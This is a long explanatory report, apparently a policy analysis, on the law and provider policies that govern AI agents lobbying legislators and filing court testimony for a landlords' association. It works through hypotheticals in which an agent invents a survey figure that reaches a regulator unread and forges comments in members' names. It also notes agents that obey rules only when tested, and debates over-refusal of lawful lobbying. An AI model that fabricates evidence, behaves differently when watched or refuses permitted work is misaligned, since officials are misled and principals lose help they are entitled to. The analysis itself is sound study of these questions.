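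The committee didn't send the new draft out for comment. It planned to discuss the draft with technical experts and litigators at its October 2026 meeting, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that it would be more than three years before any version could take effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since reported that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

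Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, suggests using the hearsay rule instead, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). Under that rule, witnesses generally can't repeat what another person told them as evidence that it is true. Bellin would extend the rule to what an AI told them, with exceptions for some AI statements, as there are for human ones. This is attractive because judges already apply the hearsay rule every day. But several of its exceptions depend on reasons people tend to be truthful, such as having no time to invent a story after a shock, and those reasons don't apply to software.

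None of this covers deepfakes, which are AI output passed off as something else, such as a fake recording of the landlord refusing to fix the boiler. At present, a court may let a jury hear a recording just because a witness says they recognise the voice. Under the committee's draft Rule 901(c), anyone who challenged a recording as a deepfake would first have to produce real evidence that it was fake. The other side would then have to convince the judge that it was probably genuine.

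The committee is holding this draft back too, partly because only 15 of 931 federal judges who answered a survey (under 2%) had faced a deepfake challenge. That figure covers only recordings that somebody challenged, so it leaves out fakes good enough to go unnoticed. OpenAI has warned that courts may have no reliable way to spot deepfakes, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

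### Legislative and agency hearings

Legislators have shown more interest than judges in hearing from machines, mostly as a demonstration. In 2018 a robot called Pepper appeared before the education committee of the UK House of Commons and played answers that its human team had prepared. In 2022 a robot artist called Ai-Da appeared before a House of Lords committee, which had supplied its questions in advance. The committee's chair said that the robot was not a witness and that its creator, Aidan Meller, was responsible for its statements.

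In the United States, Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a 2023 hearing on AI with a recording of a clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He then told the audience what they had heard. None of these events involved an AI agent trying to persuade a committee on a client's behalf.

If the landlords' association wanted to send its agent to a hearing by video link, the committee could decline to call it, because committee chairs usually choose whom to invite. Public hearings held by regulators and city councils are more open, and speakers at them often don't take an oath, so the law of evidence wouldn't keep the agent out. But officials also want to ask questions. One might ask whether the association would accept the heating rule if landlords had two extra years to replace old boilers. An agent could answer immediately, but its answer would be of little use unless the association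 had authorised it to make concessions. The director could say yes, and the members could hold the director to it.

### When nobody has read the testimony

Most written testimony to a regulator isn't sworn, so perjury doesn't apply to it, but section 1001 of the federal criminal code (18 U.S.C. 1001) does. That section makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a false statement to the government if the statement is material, meaning it could influence a decision. The maximum sentence is five years in prison in most cases.

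Section 1001 doesn't cover what a party or its lawyer submits to a judge in a court case. Perjury law and the judge's own powers apply there instead. In Congress, it covers committee investigations and reviews, but it is uncertain whether an ordinary hearing on a bill counts as either. States have their own laws on lying to state officials.

Suppose the heating rule is federal, and the regulator invites written testimony. The landlords' agent writes that a survey of 212 members put the average cost of a new boiler at $11,400. There was no survey, but the director submits the testimony without reading it.

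The software can't commit a crime, and a prosecutor would probably fail to convict the director, the association or the provider because, as with the agent's invented boiler price, no person knew the statement was false.

Small changes to the story could change that result:

- **The director avoided reading the testimony on purpose.** In 1993 the Fifth Circuit upheld a section 1001 conviction of someone who claimed not to have read the government form they had signed. The court held that people who deliberately avoid reading a form can't escape punishment for what is in it. As with wilful blindness generally, a director who was merely busy has a better defence.
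- **The director signed a statement claiming to have read the testimony.** The director knows that this claim is false, whatever the testimony contains. A defence lawyer could argue that it isn't material, but officials plausibly give more weight to testimony that a person has checked.
- **A colleague noticed the invented survey and passed the testimony on anyway.** Federal law treats someone who wilfully causes another person to commit a criminal act as if they had done it themselves. The colleague could be guilty even though the director is innocent. A director who tells the agent to make up a survey is in no better position.

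The legal risk is greater if the testimony is sworn. The main federal perjury statute covers a sworn statement that the witness "does not believe to be true", including written declarations signed under penalty of perjury. Someone who hasn't read a sentence has no belief about whether it's true, so a prosecutor could argue that the director swore to something they didn't believe. A court would probably still want proof that this was deliberate.

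The director is in the most danger when an official asks about the survey at a sworn hearing. It would be humiliating but legal to admit that the AI agent wrote that part and the director hasn't read it. But if the director falsely claims that the association surveyed its members in the spring, the director commits perjury without any involvement from the AI agent.

Regulators could adopt the certification that some courts require and ask everyone who submits written testimony to confirm that they have read it. Proving that someone gave a false confirmation would be much easier than proving that they knew a particular figure was invented. The requirement would also add almost no work for an honest association, since its director should be reading the testimony anyway.

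### Speaking for someone who can't speak

In July 2024 Jennifer Wexton, a member of Congress whose neurological illness had badly damaged her speech, addressed the House of Representatives using an AI clone of her earlier voice. Her case is the best argument against banning AI voices from hearings. A rule requiring a natural voice would have silenced her for no good reason, since she chose what to say, her colleagues knew why she was using the software, and she was in the chamber.

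Witnesses with disabilities already get help in court. A deaf witness can testify through a sign-language interpreter, who has to swear to translate truthfully. Software can't take that oath, but a person can explain to the judge how it works. A device that reads out exactly what a witness types changes very little about the testimony.

Problems start when the software rewords a witness's statement to improve it. A tenant who types slowly might enter "no heat jan, baby sick", and an AI could turn this into "My baby became ill in January because the landlord refused to repair the boiler." The tenant never claimed that the landlord refused anything, or that the cold caused the illness. Those two additions could decide the case, and a tired witness might approve them because they sound right.

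An honest arrangement would therefore limit the software to words the witness typed or selected. The witness would take the oath and answer cross-examination through the same device, with as much time as needed. The witness would tell the judge and the other side about the device in advance, which would also have helped Dewald. The device would save both the typed input and the spoken output so that a lawyer could compare them. A judge might reasonably allow a clone of the witness's own voice but refuse one that sounds tearful when the witness isn't.

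Courts can learn from the failure of facilitated communication. In the early 1990s, many people believed this technique let people with severe disabilities type messages while a helper supported their hand or arm. Some of the messages accused relatives of sexual abuse. Researchers then showed the disabled person and the helper different pictures, and the typed answers matched what the helper had seen. The helpers had been writing the messages without realising it. A judge who doubts whether a speech device's words are the witness's own could run a similar test by showing the witness an object the software can't detect and asking what it is.

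## When must an agent say that it is an AI and name its principal?

An AI agent that emails an American legislator usually has no legal duty to disclose that it is an AI or to name its principal. California's bot law covers sales and elections, the newer state chatbot laws mostly protect consumers, and federal lobbying law doesn't require an email to name an American client. The EU is stricter. Since August 2026, providers of agents that write to people on their own have had to design them to disclose that they are AI, and the European Commission thinks these agents must also name whoever they act for.

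### An AI label and a name

The landlords' agent could open an email with "I am an AI system writing about the heating rule" and never mention landlords. The aide reading it would know that software sent it, but not that it was sent for people who would have to pay for new boilers. Or the email could open with "The landlords' association asks you to oppose the heating rule" and leave the aide to assume that the director wrote it.

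The association's name is more useful to the aide than the AI label. An aide who knows that landlords sent the email can compare its figures with those of a tenants' group, ask how many members the association has, and avoid counting it as a letter from an ordinary constituent. From an AI label, the aide mainly learns that software may have invented a figure and that the email took little effort. That is useful, but the same label would apply to honest letters from people who used a chatbot to fix their grammar.

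The right name to give isn't always obvious. The Bay Area emails about gas water heaters, for example, involved a software company, a coalition and the business council behind it. An email signed by "Neighbours for Affordable Heating" might truthfully name the group that instructed the agent, but the aide reading it still wouldn't know who funded the campaign. A useful disclosure would also name whoever paid for most of it.

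Federal lobbying law partly deals with this. A registration must list outside organisations that contribute more than $5,000 a quarter to the lobbying and actively help to plan or control it. That information goes on the register, not in the email. A lobbyist who talks to an official must name the client if asked, but the matching duty for written messages covers only foreign clients. The landlords' association could therefore register properly and still send emails that don't name it.

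### State laws on bots and chatbots

California's bot law, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, has been in force since 2019. It forbids using a bot online to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, if the person using it also intends to deceive them about the content of the message in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote in an election. Clearly and conspicuously disclosing the bot is a complete defence. The section sets no penalty, but California's unfair-competition law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

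This law doesn't cover an email from the landlords' agent to a state senator, even if the agent pretends to be a tenant, because a senator's vote on a bill isn't a vote in an election and the association isn't selling anything. The email also may not count as "online", which the law defines as appearing on a public-facing website or application. The law could apply if the heating rule were on the ballot and the association had its agent pose as a tenant on social media and give voters false figures.

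*AB 410* (2025), a California bill to amend the bot law, stalled in committee in August 2025. California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI companies to embed hidden markers in generated content, but the California Assembly privacy committee's analysis of SB 1159 describes the act as covering audio, images and video, so it wouldn't help an aide tell whether an AI wrote an email.

MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026* (2026) lists Utah, California, Colorado and Maine as states that have passed or amended chatbot disclosure laws. Utah's general rule requires a business to disclose its use of generative AI in a consumer transaction if the customer clearly asks, with fines of up to $2,500 per violation. Maine's law covers businesses whose chatbots could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking the chatbot is human. Neither law applies to a lobbying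 email, because the legislator who receives it isn't the sender's customer.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires operators to tell users that the service is AI. It covers AI systems that are open to the public and mainly simulate human conversation. The duty probably doesn't extend to a legislator who receives an email from such a service, because the user is the director who types the instructions. The law may not cover an agent that mostly files documents and manages an inbox, since that may not count as a "conversational" service.

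### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since August 2, 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the amendment that postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems didn't change the substance of these transparency duties. The amendment did give providers of existing systems until December 2, 2026 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, including text, but an aide can't see those marks by reading an email.

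Article 50(1) matters most for lobbying emails. It requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this requirement to agents that manage correspondence. An agent can be interacting with someone even if it writes first, and the guidelines suggest putting an AI label at the top of the email.

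Article 50(1) would therefore cover the landlords' agent if it chose which members of the European Parliament to write to, sent the emails and answered the replies. If the director used the agent only for drafting, it wouldn't, because the legislator would be corresponding with the director. If the agent sent emails after the director approved them, coverage would depend on the director's part in the exchange. The guidelines exempt messages that humans have "properly reviewed and sent" as the main correspondents, but the mere possibility of human review isn't enough, and approving four hundred emails with one click isn't proper review.

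An agent needn't say it is an AI when that is obvious to a reasonably observant person, but the European Commission limits this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". A fluent email about boilers wouldn't qualify. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though for small companies the lower amount applies. The duty to disclose falls on the provider, so the association would be responsible only if it had built the agent itself or substantially adapted one under its own name.

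The guidelines also say that agents must disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". This is the clearest official demand for principal disclosure by AI agents, but its legal basis is weak. Article 50(1) only requires that people be informed that they are interacting with an AI system. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act. Conventus Law pointed out when discussing an earlier draft that the Act never uses the word "agent", and that the Commission had considered adding rules on agents to the amendment but decided against it. A provider could reasonably argue that the Commission was trying to put into guidance what it had left out of the law.

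Article 50(4) separately requires a label on AI-written text published to inform the public about matters of public interest. This duty falls on whoever uses the AI professionally, here the association. Private correspondence doesn't count as published, so a letter to a legislator needs no label under this rule. A comment on a regulator's website is harder to classify, because the public can read it but its purpose is to persuade the regulator. The association could avoid the question by having someone check the comment's facts and take responsibility for publishing it, since the rule exempts text reviewed this way.

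### Identifying bots to websites

The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026) would make bots identify themselves to websites instead of to readers. It defines a bot as software that accesses a website or other internet source, and expressly includes AI agents. A "stealth bot" is one that accesses a source without first disclosing its identity and purpose. A bot can disclose its identity with, for example, an accurate user-agent string, a line of text that programs send to websites to identify themselves.

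The bill would ban only some undisclosed bots. It would forbid people to use a stealth bot in a way reasonably likely to damage or burden a website's operation, or to disguise a bot as a human user in connection with a generative AI model or service. The Federal Trade Commission could seek up to $53,000 per violation, and state attorneys general could also sue. The U.S. House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee in July 2026.

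The bill probably wouldn't cover an ordinary email to a legislator, because sending one isn't the same as accessing the legislator's website. But many members of Congress take messages from the public through web forms, and regulators take comments through online portals. If the landlords' agent disguised itself as a human visitor to fill in one of these forms, the bill might apply.

Even then, the disclosure would go to the people who run the website, and the aide reading the message would see it only if the office's system passed it on. The bill also doesn't clearly require a bot to name its principal. A similar New York State Senate bill on bots that collect news articles would require the name of the company behind the software, which for the landlords' agent would normally be the provider.

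### What AI labels do to readers

Legislators can't reliably recognise AI-written letters without a label. Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* describes an experiment in which Cornell researchers sent more than 7,100 state legislators letters from supposed constituents, some written by humans and others by a predecessor of GPT-4. The legislators couldn't tell them apart, and current models write much better.

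Telling recipients that an AI wrote a letter might not make the letter less persuasive. In July 2024, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 2025). They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from -1.73 to 1.96.

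Most people in the labelled groups believed what they were told, so disbelief doesn't explain the result. But the experiment deliberately used policies that few people had strong views about. A legislator who has followed the heating rule for a year might be harder to persuade, with or without a label.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested labels in live conversations. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Participants saw no disclosure, a prominent AI label, or the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue and the order to hide its persuasive purpose. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no disclosure, 13.1 with the label alone, and 6.3 with the label and instructions.

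The AI label could add little information in that experiment, because 98% to 99% of people in every group realised they were talking to a chatbot. An aide reading an email from "a worried tenant" wouldn't know if an AI had written it. Gallegos and colleagues provide better evidence about letters, since only 31% of their participants who saw no label thought AI had written the message.

Everyone in the British experiment already knew that the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy, so the experiment didn't test whether naming the principal would halve an agent's influence. The effect fell when a fuller disclosure showed people the chatbot's orders, including the order to conceal its purpose. A line reading "on behalf of the landlords' association" is a much milder disclosure.

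In two American experiments with 3,208 people, Orchinik and Rand (2026, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*) found that a general warning may work about as well as a specific one. The general warning explained that people can instruct AI to persuade and that AI may present information selectively. Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no significant difference. Overall, warnings cut the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%), though in a separate calculation using raw points, the reduction was only about two points on a 100-point scale.

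Readers may need the details less than they need a reminder that the writer wants something. Legislators' aides presumably already know that lobbyists want something. For them, naming the association may be useful mainly because it shows that a supposed constituent is really a lobbyist.

Warnings don't always reduce an AI's influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that flattered its users, with 2,610 participants. A basic AI label didn't significantly change what people thought of the system. Explicit warnings about flattery made people trust it slightly less but had little effect on whether its advice swayed them.

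Labels can also damage trust in the sender. Schilke (2026) cites earlier research in which people who disclosed using AI lost some of their audience's trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reviews research in which readers thought news headlines with an AI label were less accurate, whether or not they were true and whether or not AI had written them, possibly because readers took the label to mean that AI had done everything without human supervision. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) found that people in the US and UK judged campaigns' use of AI to contact voters as less legitimate once they were aware of it, although participants were reacting to the idea of such contact, not to actual contact.

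These findings are compatible with the persuasion experiments, because a reader can distrust a sender and still find the argument convincing. But none of the labelling experiments tested legislators or their staff, who make different decisions. An aide who sees an AI label might accept the argument about boilers and still leave the letter out of the day's count of constituents' views. That would harm an honest tenant who used AI to write in a second language.

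### What the First Amendment allows

The First Amendment protects free speech and the right to petition the government, and a letter to a legislator involves both. It also limits the government's power to make people add statements to what they say.

The Supreme Court has protected anonymous political speech for decades. In *Talley v. California* (1960), it struck down a Los Angeles ban on handbills that didn't name the people responsible for them. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), it sided with Margaret McIntyre, who had handed out anonymous leaflets against a school tax. The state had fined her $100, according to FIRE's *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission*. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Court refused to let Alabama obtain the civil rights group's membership list, because members could have faced violence or lost their jobs.

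Lobbying is the main exception. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Supreme Court upheld a federal lobbying law but read it to cover only paid efforts to influence Congress through direct communication. According to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Harriss*, the law was meant to show Congress who the paid lobbyists were, who was funding them and how much money was involved. The Court worried about special interests "masquerading as proponents of the public weal" (quoted in Princeton University's *United States v. Harriss*). It accepted that registration might discourage some people from speaking but considered this effect indirect.

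In a brief supporting a challenge to Texas's lobbying rules, the Institute for Free Speech (2025) wants the Court to reconsider *Harriss*, arguing that the ruling sacrificed a tradition of anonymous advocacy to make legislators' jobs easier. Lower courts have already found limits to that ruling. In *Calzone v. Summers* (2019), a federal appeals court ruled that Missouri couldn't make an activist register as a lobbyist when he was not paid for his lobbying and spent no money on it.

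How closely a court examines a disclosure rule depends on what the rule does. For most economic regulations, the government needs only a rational reason, but rules that burden political speech face much tougher tests. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission*, the U.S. Supreme Court applied "exacting scrutiny", which required Ohio's rule to be narrowly tailored to an overriding state interest. In later disclosure cases, the Court has used the same name for a somewhat softer test. The rule must be substantially related to a sufficiently important government interest and, since a 2021 case about charities' donors, narrowly tailored.

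A state law requiring a label on every AI-assisted letter to an official would probably fail either version of exacting scrutiny. The state has a good reason to want to know how much real support there is behind a large number of letters. But the law would burden a tenant who used a chatbot to correct spelling and, like SB 1159's ban on false representation, would miss letters forged without AI. A ban on all false names would deal with forgeries more directly.

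The best argument for requiring an AI label is that it reveals less than a name. McIntyre could have printed "written with AI" on her leaflets and remained anonymous. But the state would struggle to explain what the label achieves. A label that makes officials distrust honest letters substantially burdens the people who write them. If the label doesn't affect how officials read letters, the state can argue only that they should have the information anyway, and in *McIntyre* the Court said that giving voters additional relevant information wasn't enough to justify making a writer disclose it.

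A narrower rule would have a better chance. A state could require organisations that pay for messages to legislators to name themselves in each message, and to say so if nobody read it before it was sent. This rule would be close to the one in *Harriss*, because it would apply to paid lobbying and direct contact. The Court has also upheld requirements that election advertisements name their sponsors, and in *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988) it suggested that a state could make paid fundraisers disclose their professional status.

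Courts might strike down even this rule, since *Harriss* was about reports to Congress, not a statement in every message. The rule would also have to require only the association's name. Requiring the names of all three hundred members could conflict with *NAACP v. Alabama*, especially if the association represented an unpopular cause and its members could show that they faced reprisals.

### Whose speech is it?

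These cases assume that a person is speaking, and some lawyers doubt that this is true of AI output. Peter Salib, a law professor, argues that AI output isn't protected speech, because nobody at the company that built the model is trying to communicate the particular thing it generates. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal case in Florida about a death linked to a chatbot, the judge declined in 2025 to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

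Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson base their case for free-speech protection of AI output on the rights of the companies that shape the models, the people who use them to write, and the people who want to read the result. They don't claim that software has rights. The Supreme Court recognised readers' rights in 1965, when it struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver foreign communist propaganda, even though the foreign senders had no clear constitutional rights.

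The dispute hardly matters for a letter that the director reads and sends. The director has adopted the words, just as a senator adopts a speechwriter's, so the letter is the association's speech. If a court treated the letter as the software's speech, a tenant's right to petition would depend on how well the tenant can write.

Open delegation is harder because the director chose the message "stop the new heating rule", but no person chose the argument about boiler prices in the agent's ninth email. The better view is that the association's speech includes that email as well as the five words the director typed. The law treats the email as the association's own act when someone complains about it, so it would be unfair to treat it as nobody's speech when the association asks for protection. But the government has a stronger case for requiring disclosure when nobody has read the message.

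The provider has a weaker claim. It chose how to train the model and may have told it to be polite or refuse certain requests, and those choices could deserve some protection. But the provider has no position on the heating rule, and requiring the association's name on the email wouldn't make the provider express one.

Legislators can also choose which messages to answer first, which is simpler than regulating what people send. In *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment doesn't require policymakers to listen to everyone who speaks to them. A legislator's office could add two questions to its web form, asking on whose behalf the message is sent and whether a person has read it, and reply first to messages that include both answers. Federal agencies have less freedom to do this with comments on proposed rules, because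 they have to consider the relevant points whether a person or an AI wrote them.

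## What should an agent refuse to do, and what should it disclose unasked?

An AI agent should refuse to forge names, invent evidence or bribe officials, even if its principal insists, and it should tell officials, unasked, whom it works for. Lawmakers have mostly regulated the people who use AI agents, so the companies that build them largely decide how the agents respond to bad instructions. Two of the biggest, OpenAI and Anthropic, have very different rules on lobbying.

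### Whom should the agent obey?

On the simplest view, an AI agent should do whatever its principal wants, within limits that the provider sets. OpenAI ranks instructions roughly this way in its Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls a "formal framework for model behavior". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarizes the February 2025 version as putting OpenAI's own rules first, then those of the business that builds a product on the model, then the user's. This ranking makes agents predictable, and a principal who gives a lawful instruction doesn't first have to persuade the agent to agree with it.

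Provider bans on lobbying let a few companies decide who gets help petitioning the government. If every large provider banned it, the landlords' association could still hire a lobbyist, but a tenants' group with no money might lose the only help it could afford. Providers also have their own political interests. OpenAI lobbies governments, and its *Usage policies* (2026) let it grant chosen partners "case-by-case exceptions" to its bans. The example it gives is national security work, not lobbying, but an association that wanted an exception would have to ask a company that itself lobbies.

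Customers can switch providers or run a downloadable model on their own computers, and so can forgers. Riedl and Desai point out that malicious users with enough hardware and skill can use models that were never trained to refuse. A provider's limits therefore restrict an ordinary tenant more than a determined fraudster.

Agents could also refuse to help some causes more often than others. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tests models with requests for petitions. Some ask for a brief supporting a government's campaign-finance rules and others for a brief opposing them, in versions set in China, Canada and an unnamed country. The study argues that authoritarian control of information reappears in what models refuse. Before each launch, Anthropic checks how evenly its Claude models treat prompts from across the political spectrum. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6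 scored 96%, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). These averages don't show whether the failures mostly hurt one side.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design agents to be loyal to their principals but refuse to break the law for them, a limit the principal couldn't remove. The paper is mainly about agents that can do computer work as well as a human expert, because such an agent could commit many crimes for a client and has no fear of prison. It would place legal duties on the agents themselves, without making them legal persons. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify that AI agents will obey the law "even when instructed not to" before giving them any government power.

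A law-following agent would help in the case of the three hundred comments in members' names, where it may be that nobody has committed an offence that requires knowledge. If the agent refuses to file them, no prosecutor has to prove what the director knew.

But the law is often unclear. The agent would have to decide whether a third comment in a week is still "ordinary participation" under SB 1159, or whether the association should have registered before the agent emailed Congress. An agent that refused whenever it detected a legal risk would be useless for lobbying, and might also refuse to tell a tenant what happens to people who withhold rent. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* objected to an early OpenAI rule against promoting or facilitating illegal activity because the rule was stricter than American law.

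Supporters can answer part of this objection by choosing which laws the agent must follow. An early proposal, *Law-Following AI 1*, covers only "some defined set" of human rules, and its author agreed in the comments that following every law seemed "both hard and unnecessary". A critic replied that an AI following human preferences would obey the obviously good laws anyway. That depends on whose preferences it follows, since the director may prefer forged comments even though the members certainly don't.

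For lobbying, a short list of rules clearly banning forgery, bribery and lying to officials would cover most of the serious harm. In doubtful cases, the agent could explain the risk and let the principal decide. Hernandez Delgado (2025) warns in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that an agent may comply only for show, a problem that a shorter list doesn't solve. The agent might refuse to forge comments in a test but forge them when nobody is checking.

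A third possibility is that an AI agent has duties to the court or the legislature as well as to its principal, as lawyers do. AI companies typically train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless. In a related proposal for shopping agents, Riedl and Desai interpret honesty and harmlessness to include loyalty to the principal and disclosure to outsiders, who need to know whom they are dealing with.

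Duties like these could make access to government less equal. A human lobbyist has no general duty to point out the weaknesses in a client's case. If AI agents had one, the association could avoid it by hiring a person, but tenants who could afford only software could not. People might also stop telling their agents the truth if the agents could report them.

### Lawyers' rules as a model

Lawyers have long had to balance loyalty to clients with honesty to courts. The usual reference is the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most states have adopted with changes. The rules don't bind software, but they show by example which duties can coexist.

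Under Rule 3.1, a lawyer may bring a claim only if it has a non-frivolous basis in law and fact, which can include a good-faith argument for changing the law. An AI agent should apply the same test before drafting a lawsuit and tell the principal plainly if the claim fails it. But it should usually still help with a claim that is merely weak, because a popular AI model that misjudges a type of claim may turn away everyone who has one, whereas a tenant wrongly turned away by one lawyer can try another.

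Rule 3.3 forbids lawyers to knowingly make false statements to a judge and requires them to correct any they have already made. They must also cite a binding decision that directly hurts their case if the other side has missed it. An AI agent could follow this part of the rule well, because it can search for unfavourable decisions with little effort. But if a client has lied in evidence, the lawyer must try to correct it and, if nothing else works, tell the judge, even though the information is confidential. AI agents shouldn't have a duty to tell the judge. An agent might misread a document or mistake a joke for a confession, and a false report could ruin an honest person's case. The agent should instead stop using the doubtful evidence and explain why to the principal and to any lawyer who will sign the filing.

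Under Rule 4.1, lawyers may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to third parties, but they generally don't have to volunteer facts that help the other side. The official comments also allow some bluffing about the price a client would accept. A lawyer could probably say "my client won't pay more than $5,000" as a bluff, but could not invent a board resolution that sets the limit. An AI agent can follow the same distinction.

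The comments to Rule 4.1 let a lawyer in a negotiation keep quiet about having a client, unless the silence would amount to fraud. That suits lobbying badly, though it may suit a land buyer who doesn't want the price to rise. Rule 3.9 is a better model for lobbying. It requires a lawyer who appears for a client at an official hearing of a legislature or agency to disclose that they are there as a representative. The rule doesn't cover an email to an aide, and it doesn't clearly require the client's name. An AI agent could go further and name its principal in one line of text, both at hearings and in emails.

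A lawyer's duty of confidentiality is harder for an agent to copy. Rule 1.6 requires lawyers to keep information about a client's case secret, with narrow exceptions such as preventing someone's death. The landlords' agent can avoid telling a legislator what compromise the association would accept. But as Bradley Heppner discovered, an AI agent can't promise the secrecy that a lawyer can. The landlords' agent should tell the director this before they discuss the weak points of the planned lawsuit.

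Lawyers for an organisation have one more duty that would suit AI agents. If someone in the organisation is breaking the law in a way that could seriously harm it, Rule 1.13 normally requires the lawyer to report this to someone more senior, and to the board if necessary. If the director orders forged comments, the agent could refuse and notify the association's board, if the board had set it up to do so. The problem would then stay inside the association, and the agent wouldn't have to accuse anyone in public.

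Two features of the lawyers' rules don't transfer to AI agents. Most of the rules on honesty apply to what a lawyer does "knowingly", and it is hard to establish what software knows. A workable substitute would be to require a source for every factual claim, so that an agent couldn't state a boiler price as fact without one. The other feature is punishment, which has no effect on software, so compliance depends on how the provider designs the agent and enforces its terms.

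### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow

OpenAI's policies in force since November 20, 2026 prohibit using its services for "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". The same words appeared in its *Usage policies* (2025), dated October 29, 2025.

The policy doesn't define lobbying, but OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as messaging at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigners may use OpenAI's products to summarise research for internal use or to draft a speech that a person will give. They may not use them to produce individualised campaign messages, "even if a human reviews them before they are sent", or to produce fake voter letters and comments.

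If OpenAI treats lobbying the same way, the landlords' director may use ChatGPT to prepare for a meeting with a senator but not to write four hundred tailored emails, even if someone reads them all carefully. If it interprets "lobbying" literally, a single letter from the association would break the rules. A tenant who writes to a senator about a cold flat isn't lobbying under the federal Act, but OpenAI hasn't adopted that definition.

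OpenAI says its restrictions on campaigns are meant to give the public and governments "more time to adapt to AI". That is a reason for a temporary ban, but the help page gives no end date. A ban on lobbying also stops honest associations that are willing to put their names on every email.

Anthropic used to ban all lobbying content too, but in 2025 it narrowed its political rules to uses that are deceptive or disruptive or that target voters, according to Tech Edition's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns*. Its *Usage Policy*, in the version effective November 12, 2026, doesn't prohibit lobbying itself, but customers may not "misrepresent or intentionally conceal the sponsorship" of messages meant to influence officials, invent supporters, run bots that claim to be human, or send officials automated messages "at scale that conceal their artificial origin".

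Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The company had already banned this, but in several sections of the policy, so it combined the bans into one section.

Anthropic's rule on sponsorship is stricter than federal lobbying law. It also fits the harm better than OpenAI's ban, because it targets the deception and leaves the association free to argue. Its weak point is the word "intentionally", because a director who leaves the association out of an email may be hiding the sponsor or may not have thought to mention it.

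OpenAI has also changed its rules on legal work. Its earlier ban on using ChatGPT for legal advice without a licensed professional is part of the Nippon Life dispute. The narrower November 2026 wording bars customers from making or supplying AI tools that give other people personal advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. A tenant who asks ChatGPT about their own eviction probably isn't breaking this rule, because they aren't offering a tool to others. OpenAI also requires human review before anyone automates high-stakes steps in areas such as law and essential government services. The 2025 version of this requirement covered "decisions", while the new one also lists "actions" and "submissions". Having an agent file a lawsuit that nobody had read would clearly break it.

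Anthropic classifies advice on a person's own legal situation, and documents for that person to sign or file, as high-risk. A qualified person must review the work before the individual receives it, and the individual must be told that AI helped produce it. These requirements are sensible for a company that sells legal advice. It is unclear how they apply to a tenant who uses Claude alone. They cover "anyone who uses our products" to make such a recommendation, but the tenant has no qualified person to ask, so applying them literally would deny help to the people who most need it.

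Anthropic requires consumer-facing chatbots, and agents that communicate directly with a customer's external users, to disclose that they are AI by the start of a chat. Its January 2026 constitution for Claude adds that Claude must never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know, even when a business has given it a human-sounding persona. A legislator who replies to an email isn't a user in this sense, but the constitution's general rule against lying still applies. OpenAI's usage policies ban deceit and impersonation but contain no general duty to disclose that a message comes from an AI.

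### Sorting the landlords' requests

The table sorts twelve things that might come up in the campaign against the heating rule. This sorting is a proposal drawn from the lawyers' rules and the providers' policies, and the law doesn't require all of it.

| What comes up | What the agent should do | Why | Contested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments from landlords who don't exist | Refuse | They mislead the regulator about how many people agree | No |
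| A citation to a case that the agent can't find | Refuse | A judge may rely on it, and the signer may be fined | No |
| A payment to a legislator for a vote | Refuse | It is a crime that no principal can authorise | No |
| Forged consent forms from members | Refuse | Members lose control of their own names | No |
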